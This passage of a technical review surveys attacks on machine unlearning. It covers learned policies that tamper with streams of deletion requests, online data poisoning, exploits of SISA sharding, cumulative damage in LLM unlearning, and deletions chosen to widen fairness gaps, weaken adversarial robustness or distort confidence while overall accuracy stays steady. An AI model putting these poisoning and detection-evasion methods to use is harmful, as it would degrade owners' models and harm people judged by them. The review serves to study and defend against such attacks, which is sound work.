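which should be more accurate because part of it is a cost that the attacker has actually observed. Training also adjusts the actor towards actions with lower estimated costs. In this way, the policy can come to include alterations that cost more now but save more later.

To practise, the attacker needs realistic requests. The attacker doesn't know the distribution $P$, but can record the requests that arrive and compute an estimate, $\hat P$. Zhao and colleagues describe an attacker who updates this estimate after every request, solves the decision problem again and uses the solution for one step only. To reduce computation in their experiments, they trained the policy once, on data from before the attack, and then kept it fixed. The fixed policy still reacts to changes in the model, but cannot correct a poor estimate of which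 requests are coming.

### The price of a wrong estimate

Theorem 2 in Zhao and colleagues' paper limits how much the attacker can lose by planning with $\hat P$ instead of $P$. It measures the error in the estimate by the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if the attacker expects requests to delete each of the numbers 1 to 10 with equal probability, but the real requests are for 2 to 11 with equal probability, the distance is 1.

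Let $J$ be the attacker's expected total cost on the real stream, $\Phi^*$ the best policy for the real distribution and $\hat\Phi^*$ the best policy for the estimated one. If the error in the estimate is at most $\upsilon$, then

$$\big|J(\Phi^*) - J(\hat\Phi^*)\big| \;\le\; \upsilon\, \Omega \big( L_1 (L_2 \zeta + 2) + \Psi L_2 \zeta \big).$$

Everything after $\upsilon$ is a constant. $L_1$ and $L_2$ limit how sharply the loss and its gradient can change, $\zeta$ depends on how the owner updates the model, and the theorem shows that $\Psi$ and $\Omega$ exist. Halving the error in the estimate therefore halves the bound on the attacker's loss, and an attacker who watched a steady stream for long enough would have a nearly optimal plan.

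The theorem gives no values for $\Psi$ and $\Omega$, so it doesn't show how long is long enough. It also compares the best possible policies, but DDPG may find a worse one. And it assumes a strongly convex loss, so it doesn't cover deep networks.

### The experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on sequences of 300 requests that mixed additions, deletions and modifications. They used three datasets: a synthetic set of 10,000 samples with 20 features, the Adult census data with 23,374 samples, and the 1s and 7s from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. In the main experiment, the owner used first-order unlearning.

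They first let the attacker alter every request. On all three datasets, the Euclidean distance between the model and the target fell steadily over the 300 steps. The distance did not approach zero when the attacker left the requests unchanged or added random noise to them.

Zhao and colleagues then varied the number of altered requests and measured how far the resulting model was from the one produced by altering all 300. This distance shrank as the attacker altered more requests. They report that the learned policy could skip some requests and still end up with a comparable model, while random noise brought the model hardly any closer. They describe this as a trend and don't say how many alterations are enough. Some of the trend is built into the comparison, because altering all 300 requests produces the reference model itself.

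These comparisons support the claim that the learned changes work better than noise. The evidence on timing is weaker because the random attacker differs from the learned one both in what it adds to the records and in when it acts. Applying the learned changes at randomly chosen steps would have shown how much the timing contributes.

The experiments also mix deletion attacks with ordinary data poisoning, because the attacker can alter additions too. Zhao and colleagues give no separate results for additions, deletions and modifications, and their curves would look much the same if tampered additions had caused most of the damage. Running the attack on a stream of deletions alone would show how much damage tampered deletions can do.

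The second experiment bears on whether honest requests strengthen or weaken a stream of malicious ones, a question Jasiorski and colleagues left open. When the attacker altered only some of the 300 requests, the owner carried out the rest as their senders intended. These honest requests didn't stop the model from approaching the attacker's result, at least on these datasets.

### Distance is not damage

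All these results measure how far the model's parameters are from a target, rather than lost accuracy or wrong answers. The success rates in Zhao and colleagues' paper come from the static attack, although Shafi K. P. and colleagues describe both of the paper's attacks as having consistently high success rates.

How far a model's parameters move does not determine how much its predictions change. Logistic regression, one of the simple classifiers Zhao and colleagues used, multiplies each feature by a weight and chooses a class according to whether the total is above or below zero. Halving all the weights, including the constant term, can move the parameters a long way without changing any predicted class. A small move in another direction could change the prediction for an example near the boundary. A model that reaches a harmful target will do the intended harm, but a model that has moved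 80% of the way there may do most of that harm or none of it.

It is also unclear how far an owner who retrains would let the model drift. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a strongly convex loss, deleting $m$ of $N$ records moves the best parameters by at most

$$\frac{2L}{MN}\, m,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the loss can change and $M$ is a lower limit on how sharply it curves. If all 23,374 Adult samples were in the training set, 300 deletions could move the best parameters by at most about $0.026\, L/M$. The first-order update has no such limit, because its effect depends on a step size that the owner chooses. A stream of requests might therefore push a model much further under first-order unlearning than under retraining.

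The attack is harder to carry out on larger models because the policy takes all the model's parameters as input. A logistic regression on the Adult data has about 58 parameters, while ResNet-18, the network used in many of the static experiments, has about 11 million. Zhao and colleagues list logistic regression and a two-layer network among their models, and either is enough for the three datasets in the sequential tests. For a large model, an attacker could perhaps give the policy a short summary instead, but the theory would no longer apply directly.

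### Who could do this

Zhao and colleagues call their threat model "very restricted" because the attacker owns no training data, but the attacker is powerful in other respects. They can read and rewrite other people's requests, see the model's parameters after every update, and know how the owner unlearns. They also have earlier data for estimating the stream and a target model from a static attack, which normally requires knowing some of the training records. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an attacker without access to the model could practise on a substitute, but their black-box experiments cover only the static attack.

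An employee of the model's owner might have all this access, but could often damage the model more directly. A more plausible attacker is a firm that submits deletion requests for many customers to a company that publishes its model's weights after each update. The firm could read the weights and would have a reason to handle the requests. But it would control only its own customers' requests, and a customer who later checked whether their record was gone might expose the attack.

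### Online data poisoning, the forerunner

Most of the mathematics comes from an earlier attack on models that learn continuously from new data. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) considered an attacker who sees each new training record and can change it just before the model learns from it. The state of the control problem is the current model and the incoming record. Only the next record is random, and the attacker estimates the distribution of records from those already seen. One of the paper's two methods for finding a policy is deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG).

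Zhao and colleagues replaced the ordinary training step with an unlearning update and added deletions and modifications. They also changed the penalty on the attacker. In the 2019 version, the penalty grows with the size of the change, so an attacker can make many tiny changes with little penalty. Zhao and colleagues set the same penalty for any change within the permitted size, which favours a few alterations that use as much of the allowance as possible.

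Zhang, Zhu and Lessard also made a comparison that is missing from the 2023 experiments. They included a *greedy* attacker, who minimises the cost of the current step and ignores the future, and an idealised *clairvoyant* attacker, who knows every record that will arrive. In one test, the model tracked the centres of two clusters of numbers, which would settle at −1 and +1 if left alone. The attacker wanted to drive them to −3 and +3. These were the total costs over 500 steps:

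| Attacker | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|
| None | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| DDPG | 1,267 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

The greedy attacker did little better than no attacker, because the choice with the lowest penalty at each step was a small change that never moved the centres far. The DDPG attacker made large changes early on, despite the higher penalty. These pushed the centres quickly towards their targets, and it then needed only small changes to keep them there. On ten real datasets, the greedy attacker again achieved little, while DDPG came close to the clairvoyant attacker on most of them.

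This is good evidence that planning can help an attacker against a model that learns from a stream. It may not carry over to Zhao and colleagues' setting, where the attacker must keep every change imperceptible and so can't make a large early change to set up later damage. The 2023 experiments didn't include a greedy attacker, so they don't show whether the decision process was necessary or whether altering each request in the most immediately useful way would have worked as well.

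The 2019 paper has its own version of Theorem 2, with explicit constants. If the estimated and true distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total, and no single step costs more than $C$, the attacker loses at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, C\, \varepsilon}{(1 - \gamma)^2}$$

by planning with the estimate. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this is $9{,}900\, C \varepsilon$. The total cost can never exceed $100\, C$ anyway, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01. In practice the attacker did well with far less precision, using just 1,000 records from before the attack. Training the policy was slow, however. It took 24 hours on a desktop processor for models with a few dozen parameters, and the researchers had compressed the MNIST images from 784 numbers to 30 beforehand.

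### Later work

Research from 2025 and 2026 has taken up parts of this idea, but none of the closest successors trains a policy to decide which requests to alter as they arrive. DDPA, the attack in *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, also steers the model's parameters to one target and then another. It does so by deleting planted records, which the attacker chooses by geometry, without learning when to act. In timed tests of attacks with two, three and five requests, each aimed at a different target, DDPA was the fastest method because it reused one set of planted records.

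They also ran Zhao and colleagues' 2023 attack for comparison. On CIFAR-100 with a VGG-16 network, it succeeded between 80% and 90% of the time under five unlearning methods. This is evidence that the attack still works with 100 classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten. But the comparison measures success before and after a single round of unlearning, so it is stronger evidence for the static attack than for the sequential one.

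For large language models, an attacker may not need a policy. *FIT to Forget* reports that when researchers applied plain gradient ascent to Llama-3-8B, accuracy on both forgotten and retained data fell rapidly after only 25 successive requests, even though nobody had chosen or timed those requests to do harm. The paper's own, more careful unlearning method held up over as many as 300 requests, the same number as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

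Cianfarani and Cohen study a similar exchange in which a requester deletes one record at a time and either reacts to each new model or fixes the whole order in advance. The requester chooses which records to delete instead of waiting for other people's requests, and has a fixed number of deletions instead of a penalty for each one. They measure harm as the increase in the model's error on new examples, which is a much better measure of damage than distance to a target.

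Theoretical guarantees for owners have also begun to cover streams of deletions. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) offers one, but assumes that the requests are independent of the models the owner has released. The guarantee does not apply to the attack that Zhao and colleagues describe, because the attacker reads the current parameters before deciding what to alter.

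## Whether acting over time gains the attacker anything

Spreading deletion requests over weeks gives the model's owner more chances to notice the attack, so it is worthwhile only if it brings a benefit that a single batch can't. "Sequential" covers three possible sources of that benefit. The owner may process requests one at a time, so that each update starts from the model the last one produced. The requester may be adaptive, choosing later requests after seeing how the model changed. The requester may also be collective, choosing requests with the whole training set in view. An attack can have any one of these features without the others, and their value to the attacker differs greatly.

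### Adaptive and collective requesters

Cianfarani and Cohen define a deletion requester as a rule that picks up to $k$ records to delete, choosing each one based on everything the requester has seen so far. A nonadaptive requester may look at the initial model $\theta^0$ but must then fix the whole order of deletions. In their example, a company publishes its weights only after unlearning every request together. Bob leaves his data in because the draft model doesn't repeat his personal information, but the published model does. Unlike an adaptive requester, he can't respond to the change.

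An individual requester behaves like a set of people who can't compare notes, such as participants in a medical study who don't know one another's names. Formally, a scoring rule $s$, fixed without sight of the training set, gives each record a score, and the record with the highest score goes first:

$$u^t = \arg\max_{z \in D^{t-1}} s\big(z, \theta^0, \dots, \theta^{t-1}\big).$$

Here $D^{t-1}$ is the data still in the training set before request $t$. A nonadaptive individual uses only $\theta^0$ in the score. A collective requester can use the whole training set.

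The *adaptivity gap* is the largest ratio, across learning problems, of the expected harm done by the best adaptive requester to that done by the best nonadaptive one. The *collectivity gap* compares collective with individual requesters in the same way. A gap of 1 means that the added ability never increases the expected harm.

### A model in which only whole groups count

To calculate these gaps, Cianfarani and Cohen use a very simple learning problem. The population consists of $m$ groups, such as species of bird. Group $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the population, and all its members have the same binary label. The training set contains $n_i$ records from group $i$. A learner that has seen even one record from a group labels the whole group correctly. If a group is missing from the training data, the learner has to guess and is wrong half the time.

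Deleting some of a group's records therefore changes nothing, but deleting the last one raises the model's error by $p_i/2$. If $E$ is the set of groups that the requester manages to empty, the harm is

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{i \in E} p_i, \qquad \text{where} \quad \sum_{i \in E} n_i \le k.$$

This is the knapsack problem, in which someone packs a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable set of items. Each group is an item whose weight is the number of records to delete and whose value is its share of the population. Suppose the attacker can delete 10 records. One group has 7 records and a 30% share, two others each have 5 records and a 20% share, and the rest of the population is in a group too large to empty. Deleting the most valuable group first raises the error by 15 percentage points and leaves 3 deletions, too few to empty another group, whereas deleting the two smaller groups raises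 it by 20 points.

A collective requester knows every $n_i$ and can solve this problem exactly, given enough computing time. An individual requester knows the shares but not the counts, which vary randomly around their averages. This requester therefore faces a harder version of the knapsack problem, in which the packer learns an item's weight only after putting it in the bag.

### Why watching doesn't help someone who knows the data

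Suppose the owner retrains from scratch after every deletion. Cianfarani and Cohen prove that the adaptivity gap for collective requesters is then exactly 1, for any learning algorithm and any measure of harm. The proof takes four steps:

1. After $k$ deletions, the owner's model is $A(D \setminus U)$, where $U$ is the set of deleted records. Its probability distribution depends on which records are in $U$, but not on their order or on the models in between.
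2. Each possible $U$ therefore has a fixed expected harm, $F(U)$. There are finitely many sets of size $k$, so at least one of them, $U^*$, has the highest expected harm.
3. A collective requester knows $D$ and the learning algorithm, so they can find $U^*$ before making any request.
4. An adaptive requester also ends up with some set of $k$ records, perhaps a different one depending on what they saw. Their expected harm is an average of $F$ over those sets, and an average can't exceed $F(U^*)$.

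The theorem assumes unlimited computing power. With 25,000 records and 9,000 deletions, no one can check every possible set of deletions, so a real attacker has to rely on shortcuts. The theorem also covers only requesters who choose their own deletions. It doesn't apply to the learned attack policy of Zhao and colleagues, which alters requests that arrive at random, so an attacker using it can't plan everything in advance.

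### What the two powers are worth

Knowing the training set can help the requester even when adapting does not. Suppose two groups each make up half the population, and a large training set has an expected $N$ records. The requester can delete up to $N/2$ records, the expected size of one group. Each group has about an even chance of being small enough to delete completely, but the requester can almost never delete both. Deleting one group completely raises the error by $\frac{1}{4}$.

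| Groups small enough to empty | Probability | Expected harm, collective | Expected harm, individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Only one of them | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 3/16 | 1/8 |

The difference comes entirely from the middle case, in which the collective requester knows which group is smaller and the individual has to guess. The ratio of 3/16 to 1/8 is 3/2, so the collectivity gap is at least 3/2. Watching the model doesn't help the individual. Each deletion brings a group closer to empty, so switching to the other group partway through only wastes deletions. The 3/2 ratio therefore holds for adaptive requesters too.

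Individuals can gain a little from adapting when there are more groups. Cianfarani and Cohen searched over problems with three groups and found one in which the best adaptive individual they considered did 1.064 times as much harm as the best nonadaptive one. That problem has about 50 records, a budget of 40 deletions, and groups with shares of 0.41, 0.42 and 0.18 of the population (as printed, these add up to slightly more than 1). The requester first empties one of the large groups. If that takes few deletions, the other large group is worth trying next, but if it takes many, the small group is a safer choice.

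An advantage of 6.4% is small, but it is only a lower bound, and nobody has established an upper bound for this setting. Researchers have found gaps of at least 1.37 in the general knapsack problem with uncertain weights, but their examples use specially constructed weight distributions that can't occur in this model.

An individual may also learn about other people's data over time and become more like a collective requester. Cohen and colleagues describe a task in which this happens even with perfect retraining. A service holds a list of whole numbers, counts how many times each number appears, and publishes how many of these counts leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The attacker has contributed many copies of every number, always a multiple of three, and wants to know whether somebody else contributed a 7. The attacker deletes two of their own 7s, so the number of 7s they have left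 gives a remainder of 1. If someone else's 7 is also on the list, the remainder is 2 and the published figure rises by one. Deleting a third 7 makes the attacker's count a multiple of three again, and they can move on to the next number. Ordinary learning tasks leak information much less conveniently, but the example shows that a requester can gain information from a sequence of models that no single model would provide.

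### The CIFAR-10 results

Cianfarani and Cohen's image experiment seems to contradict their theorem. With full retraining, accuracy ended at 81.6% when the attacker ranked the training data by Shapley value once, but at 62.7% when the attacker recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 deletions, even though both attackers knew the whole training set.

This is consistent with the theorem, which compares the best possible attackers, because neither of these is one. Ranking by Shapley value is a greedy shortcut, and it can go wrong when records duplicate one another. In an example from Cianfarani and Cohen, one record comes from group $a$, which is a third of the population, and two come from group $b$, which is the rest. All three records have a Shapley value of 1/6. But deleting the $a$ record raises the error by 1/6, while deleting a single $b$ record leaves the error unchanged, because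 the model can still learn the label from the other one.

With a budget of two deletions, the best plan is to delete both $b$ records, which raises the error by 1/3. An attacker who uses the one-off ranking has to break ties at random and achieves 2/9 on average. Recalculating the ranking after the first deletion raises the average to 5/18, because once one $b$ record is deleted, the value of the other rises from 1/6 to 1/3 and the attacker deletes it next. This is still less than the 1/3 an attacker could achieve by planning perfectly and never looking at the model. CIFAR-10 probably behaves similarly, since it contains many images from which a model learns much the same thing.

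The attacker also doesn't need to see the owner's new models to recalculate, since someone who knows the training set can plan the same deletions in advance. The estimates in the experiment used features from a trained network, but an attacker with the training set could train one. Cianfarani and Cohen call the recalculated version the "adaptive Shapley requester", but an attacker who plans this way is nonadaptive by their own definition.

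Two other attackers in the experiment did use the updated models. One deleted the images that the current model fitted best, and the other deleted those most exposed to membership inference. With retraining, both did almost the same damage as their nonadaptive versions. This is limited evidence that seeing the updated models doesn't help an attacker, because neither attacker was trying to reduce accuracy.

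The experiment provides little evidence about the collectivity gap. The researchers built an individual Shapley attacker that valued each image against 25,000 images outside the training set. This attacker did less damage than random deletion, which the researchers attribute to a noisy estimate of the images' values.

Recalculating mattered much less under SCRUB, where a difference between the two rankings appeared only after about 3,000 deletions. SCRUB may resist this attack because it starts from a model that has already learned from all 25,000 images. If so, some of its resistance could come from incomplete forgetting. The experiment measured only accuracy, which isn't enough to distinguish real robustness from a failure to unlearn.

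### When the owner keeps old random choices

The theorem relies on each retraining run starting afresh. SISA also retrains, but it keeps its original random split into shards. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can exploit this fixed split.

In their example, every training record has exactly one duplicate. The owner divides the records at random among three shards, and each shard's model memorises its own records. The combined model gives the right answer only if at least two of the three shard models have memorised the record. Two copies of a record land in different shards two-thirds of the time, so the combined model is right on about two-thirds of the training data. The attacker queries the combined model and requests deletion of every record the model gets right. The remaining pairs each have both copies in the same shard, so the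 model is wrong on all of them. If the owner retrained from scratch with a new random split, accuracy would return to about two-thirds.

Seeing the model helps this attacker a great deal, unlike under full retraining. But they need to see it only once, because they can check which records the original model gets right and submit all the deletions together. Gupta and colleagues call this adaptive because the requests depend on a published model, while Cianfarani and Cohen would call it nonadaptive because they allow a nonadaptive requester to see $\theta^0$. SISA's guarantee can therefore fail against a static attack.

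The guarantee did not cover the deletion requests in Zhao and colleagues' static attack on SISA. The requests all arrived together, but the white-box attacker chose them after seeing the trained model. The 67% success rate on CIFAR-10 could therefore partly reflect the particular split into shards, which makes it weaker evidence against exact unlearning than the same rate would be if the owner had retrained everything with a new split.

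Gupta and colleagues also tested a more realistic attack on three image datasets, with two or six shards and the shard models made public. Neural networks tend to be overconfident about examples they were trained on, so the attacker guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident of its correct label. The attacker then deleted the images that seemed to belong to half of the shards. With full retraining, the targeted shards would be less accurate than the others half the time. The actual frequency differed enough from one half to disprove SISA's guarantee for adaptive requests. The test shows that the results differ from those of full retraining, but it doesn't measure how much harm an attacker could do.

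Gupta and colleagues propose using differential privacy, which adds random noise so that published results reveal little about any one input. Here the noise hides the random choices made during training, such as the split into shards. They prove that an unlearning guarantee for nonadaptive requests then extends to adaptive ones in a slightly weaker form. Each answered query uses up some of the protection, and the owner has to retrain fully when it runs out. They acknowledge that their theorem gives no useful guarantee in most realistic settings, but modest noise during training defeated their own attack.

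Some methods need no such remedy because they have no hidden random choices for an attacker to exploit. They include unlearning procedures that use no randomness and those that draw their random noise only after a request arrives, as some certified methods for convex models do.

### Loss that builds up

With approximate unlearning, splitting a batch into separate requests can change the result even if no one watches the model. Take the mean of the numbers 1 to 10 again, with the second-order update. Deleting 9 and 10 together gives 4.7. Deleting 10 first gives 5.05, and deleting 9 from that model gives

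$$5.05 + \frac{5.05 - 9}{9} \approx 4.61.$$

An attacker who wants a low mean does slightly better by sending two requests. Here the extra shift brings the model closer to the correct value of 4.5, but with language models, each further update usually does more damage.

Ren and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical method that reduces a model's usefulness by 3% each round. If each round removes 3% of what the previous one left, the model keeps $0.97^{20}$, or about 54%, of its usefulness after 20 rounds. They note that real losses per round are often much larger.

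Real losses can also grow from one round to the next. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2025) compared unlearning several sets of data one after another with unlearning each set on its own, starting from the original model. Even when the two approaches forgot the requested data about equally well, unlearning in sequence harmed the model's general performance more, and the difference grew with each request. The paper calls this "cascading degradation" and attributes it to applying the full unlearning procedure to later sets that the model has already partly forgotten, which removes too much.

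Several tests from 2026 measured the losses. In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues made five requests to a small Llama model, each to forget two invented authors. Their utility score combines performance on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* reports four requests involving news articles, using SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues ran three rounds with growing forget sets. The methods they tested included RMU, which disrupts a model's internal representation of unwanted text. *FIT to Forget* covers 300 requests to Llama-3-8B and scores how closely performance on retained data matches that of a model never trained on the forget set.

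| Test | Method | Requests or rounds | Performance on what should remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belieni and colleagues | Gradient ascent | 5 | 0.599 originally, 0.159 at the end |
| Belieni and colleagues | NPO | 5 | 0.599 originally, 0.496 at the end |
| *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* | SimNPO | 4 | 0.475 after the first, 0.298 after the last |
| Hu and colleagues | NPO and RMU | 3 | Down by about 0.15 |
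| *FIT to Forget* | NPO | 300 | 0.28 after 60, 0.09 after 300 |
| *FIT to Forget* | NPO with a drift penalty | 300 | 0.68 after 60, 0.60 after 300 |

The scores measure different things, so only the change within each row is meaningful. In the first row, the fall under gradient ascent is equivalent to a loss of about 23% per request, far more than Ren and colleagues' 3%. None of these tests used requests chosen to cause harm.

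Each of these papers also proposes a way to slow the losses. Belieni and colleagues restrict each update so that it barely affects how the model processes data it has already unlearned. With this change, utility under gradient ascent ended at 0.461 instead of 0.159. The contrastive method cut SimNPO's loss of retained knowledge from 37.1% to 3.0%, but its forgetting weakened with each request. Hu and colleagues' method lost 0.08.

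Results for the same method can vary widely between papers. The method proposed in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* scored 0.62 after 300 requests in *FIT to Forget*. In Belieni and colleagues' test, its utility fell to 0.018 after only three requests. Different models, data and settings may explain the difference, but a model owner can't safely assume that a published result will hold for their own system.

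An attacker can exploit accumulated damage just by sending many deletion requests. Overlapping requests may work best, since *FIT to Forget* links much of the damage to repeatedly suppressing words the requests share. But a model that loses most of its usefulness after five honest requests would be unusable even without an attacker. The danger is greater with a method that is good enough to deploy but does a little damage with each request, because an attacker can then quickly cause damage that would otherwise take years.

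The owner can remove this advantage by making each update independent of the last. Ren and colleagues suggest unlearning the entire forget set together each time. If the owner does this from a saved copy of the original model, the result depends only on which records people have deleted, so the proof for full retraining applies again. A collective requester who also knows the original model then gains nothing by watching later models. The drawback is that the owner has to keep a model that is still influenced by everyone's deleted data.

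### Certifying a long sequence

*Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (October 2026) tries to limit accumulated loss mathematically. A standard certificate compares the current model with one retrained without any of the records deleted so far. As deletions accumulate, the owner has to add more noise or do more computation to pass this comparison. For each request, the paper instead uses a comparison with a scenario in which the current requester's data was never in the training set, but all the earlier deletions happened just as they did.

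After each request, the owner runs a fixed number $K$ of training steps on the remaining data, with some added noise. Let $x_r$ be the expected extra loss after $r$ requests, compared with the best possible model for the remaining data. For a smooth, strongly convex loss,

$$x_r \;\le\; q^r x_0 + B q^2 \left[ \left( \frac{g}{1 - q} \right)^2 + \frac{p h^2}{1 - q} \right].$$

Here $q$ is a number below 1 that limits how much of an earlier error survives the $K$ steps, $g$ is the largest number of records in a request, $p$ is the number of parameters, $h$ is the largest ratio of a request's size to the leakage its certificate allows, and $B$ is a constant. The first term fades as requests accumulate and the second doesn't depend on $r$, so the bound levels off.

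The researchers tested this on handwritten digits from 2,480 people, using a simple classifier on top of a pretrained network. Each of 100 requests removed all of one person's digits. Accuracy was 88.4% before the requests. Over the sequence, it averaged 87.4% with 51 steps per request and 81.0% with 5. Full retraining took 200 steps and kept accuracy at 88.3%.

The bound would not protect against a requester who deletes the most valuable data, because it compares the model with the best one that the remaining records allow, and that model may itself be poor. The certificate also assumes that requests are independent, an assumption that a coordinated group could easily violate.

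The researchers tested what happens when one user's deletion is split into several requests. They planted an artificial user with 16 copies of a mislabelled image and measured how well an attacker could tell that this user's data had once been in the training set. On their scale, zero means the attacker can't tell at all, and the certificate's limit was 0.30. The measured leakage was 0.15 when the user's data was deleted in one request. It rose to 0.36, 0.56 and 0.91 when the owner certified the same deletion as two, four and eight separate requests. For an ordinary user it never exceeded 0.14. This is a loss of privacy rather than damage to the model. The owner can prevent it by certifying related requests together, but this requires knowing which requests are related, and coordinated requesters have a reason to hide that.

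## Harms that overall accuracy does not show

An owner who tests the model after each deletion will probably notice a large fall in overall accuracy and can restore the earlier version. An attacker therefore has good reason to keep overall accuracy steady. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time on each of two equally large groups. If deletions cut the error rate to 5% for one group and raise it to 15% for the other, overall accuracy is still 90%. A single wrong answer is even easier to miss, since one extra error among 10,000 test images lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

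To cause harm that overall accuracy does not show, the attacker changes the loss function used to choose deletion requests. The new loss might reward unequal treatment or misplaced confidence, and a second term can reward accuracy on everything else.

### Unequal treatment of groups

Two definitions of fairness are common in this research. Let $\hat Y$ be a model's yes-or-no prediction (1 or 0), $Y$ the correct answer, and $S$ the group a person belongs to, $a$ or $b$. Demographic parity requires "yes" predictions to be equally common in both groups:

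$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = a) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = b).$$

Equalized odds requires the same equality among people whose correct answer is "yes", and again among those whose correct answer is "no". If 60% of the women on a course pass and 40% of the men do, a model that predicts every result correctly violates demographic parity but satisfies equalized odds. Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, measure violations of equalized odds by

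$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \big| P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = a, Y = y) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = b, Y = y) \big|,$$

which ranges from 0 to 1.

An attacker can widen these gaps without much skill. In their 2023 paper, Zhao and colleagues used COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants for studying predictions of reoffending. They unlearned randomly chosen records of white defendants, the smaller of the two racial groups they compared. Both fairness gaps grew as they deleted more records, up to half of that group. The gaps were already large before any deletion, at roughly 0.25 or more, and grew by about 0.1 at most, to no more than roughly 0.35. An attacker would need a coordinated campaign to get so many records deleted.

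Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Fairness in Educational Data Mining*, designed an attack that chooses the records and tries to preserve accuracy. The attacker looks for deletions that maximise

$$L_{\text{fair}} - \lambda L_{\text{train}},$$

where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the ordinary loss on the remaining data and $\lambda$ sets its weight. To calculate $L_{\text{fair}}$, the attacker compares each student in one group with every student in the other group who had the same result, averages the sizes of the differences between the model's raw scores, and squares the average. The search uses the same relaxed 0-to-1 variables as the 2023 attack. One weakness of this loss is that differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. An attacker could therefore raise it by making everyone's scores more extreme, without favouring either group, so the better test is whether the gap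 in equalized odds grows.

The gap grew when the researchers tested the attack on student records. They used three datasets, with gender as the sensitive feature in the main tests. On one, with 649 students and a logistic regression model, they report an "increment ratio" of about 2.1 for the gap, compared with less than 0.1 for random deletions. If this ratio is the increase divided by the starting gap, as the low figure for random deletions suggests, the gap rose from 0.036 to about 0.11. The attack also worked under SISA, and on a larger dataset it widened the gaps when poverty or disability was the sensitive feature.

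The claim that accuracy stays the same has weaker support. The researchers tested the deletion of whole records on nine combinations of dataset and model. Accuracy rose in two, fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points in three, and fell by about 4 to 7 points in the other four, which an owner might well investigate. For requests that change only part of a record, several of the reported accuracy figures are identical for two datasets, down to the margins of error, which suggests a copying mistake.

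Developers can include a fairness penalty in training, but this makes unlearning harder. The penalty compares pairs of people, so deleting one person removes their comparisons with everyone in the other group. Most fast unlearning methods assume that each record contributes a separate term to the loss. Oesterling and colleagues derived a second-order update that accounts for the comparisons. It closely matched retraining with the same penalty, both after random deletions and after deletions from only the larger or only the smaller group. They did not test deletions optimised by an attacker.

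### Weaker resistance to altered inputs

Adversarial training can make a network more resistant to evasion attacks, which use slightly altered inputs, by training it on images altered in the same way. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, found that unlearning can undo some of this protection. When they deleted a random 2% to 10% of the training data from adversarially trained models, the models became less accurate on altered images. The researchers attribute this to adversarial training's especially heavy dependence on the training data.

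Their Adversarial Unlearning Attack (AdvUA) chooses deletions that make particular images easier to attack. Its loss has two parts, both based on the network's internal representation of each image, $H(x)$. The first rewards deletions that leave a target image far from its nearest remaining training examples, because a network tends to be less reliable where it has seen little data. The second part favours deleting neighbours that lie in the direction in which an alteration would push the target. For a target $x_v$ and neighbour $x_i$, the attacker measures this by the cosine

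$$\frac{\big(H(x_i) - H(x_v)\big) \cdot \nabla_H L(x_v)}{\|H(x_i) - H(x_v)\| \; \|\nabla_H L(x_v)\|},$$

which is close to 1 when the two directions match.

The researchers chose target images that the adversarially trained model had classified correctly even when altered. After they unlearned 100 training images per target, alterations of the same size fooled the model about 88% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 90% on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Deleting each target's nearest neighbours was much less effective, and deleting random images was even less so. Under SISA, with 50 deletions per target, the attack succeeded about 66% of the time on CIFAR-10.

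AdvUA also helped an attacker who could not see the model. On ImageNet with ordinary networks, image alterations designed on a substitute model fooled a different network 61% of the time without unlearning and 96% of the time after 30 deletions.

The paper's main results don't include accuracy on unaltered images after the attack, so they don't directly show that an ordinary test would miss the damage. It plausibly would, since 100 deleted images are only 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training set. But an attacker with many targets would need many more deletions.

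A model's resistance to altered images after unlearning also depends on the original model. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) compares networks before and after grokking, an improvement on new data that can come long after a network has fitted its training data. After unlearning on CIFAR-10, the grokked networks were substantially more resistant to altered images.

### False confidence

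A hospital might let a model handle the scans it is confident about and send the rest to a doctor. Without changing any of the model's diagnoses, an attacker could make it overconfident, so that its mistakes bypass the doctor, or underconfident, so that the doctor has too many scans to read.

To make a model underconfident, the 2025 attack on predictive uncertainty by Qian and colleagues uses a loss equal to the gap between the model's confidence in its predicted label and its confidence in the runner-up. The loss is zero once the two are equal, so the attacker gains nothing by pushing further and changing the label. A second term makes the target's low confidence look less suspicious by making its probabilities resemble those of typical images with the same predicted label.

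A version of the attack that combined overconfidence and underconfidence also worked on two datasets besides CIFAR-10. Calibration error rose from 0.204 to 0.431 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.139 to 0.353 on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Random deletions raised it to only 0.209 and 0.191, respectively.

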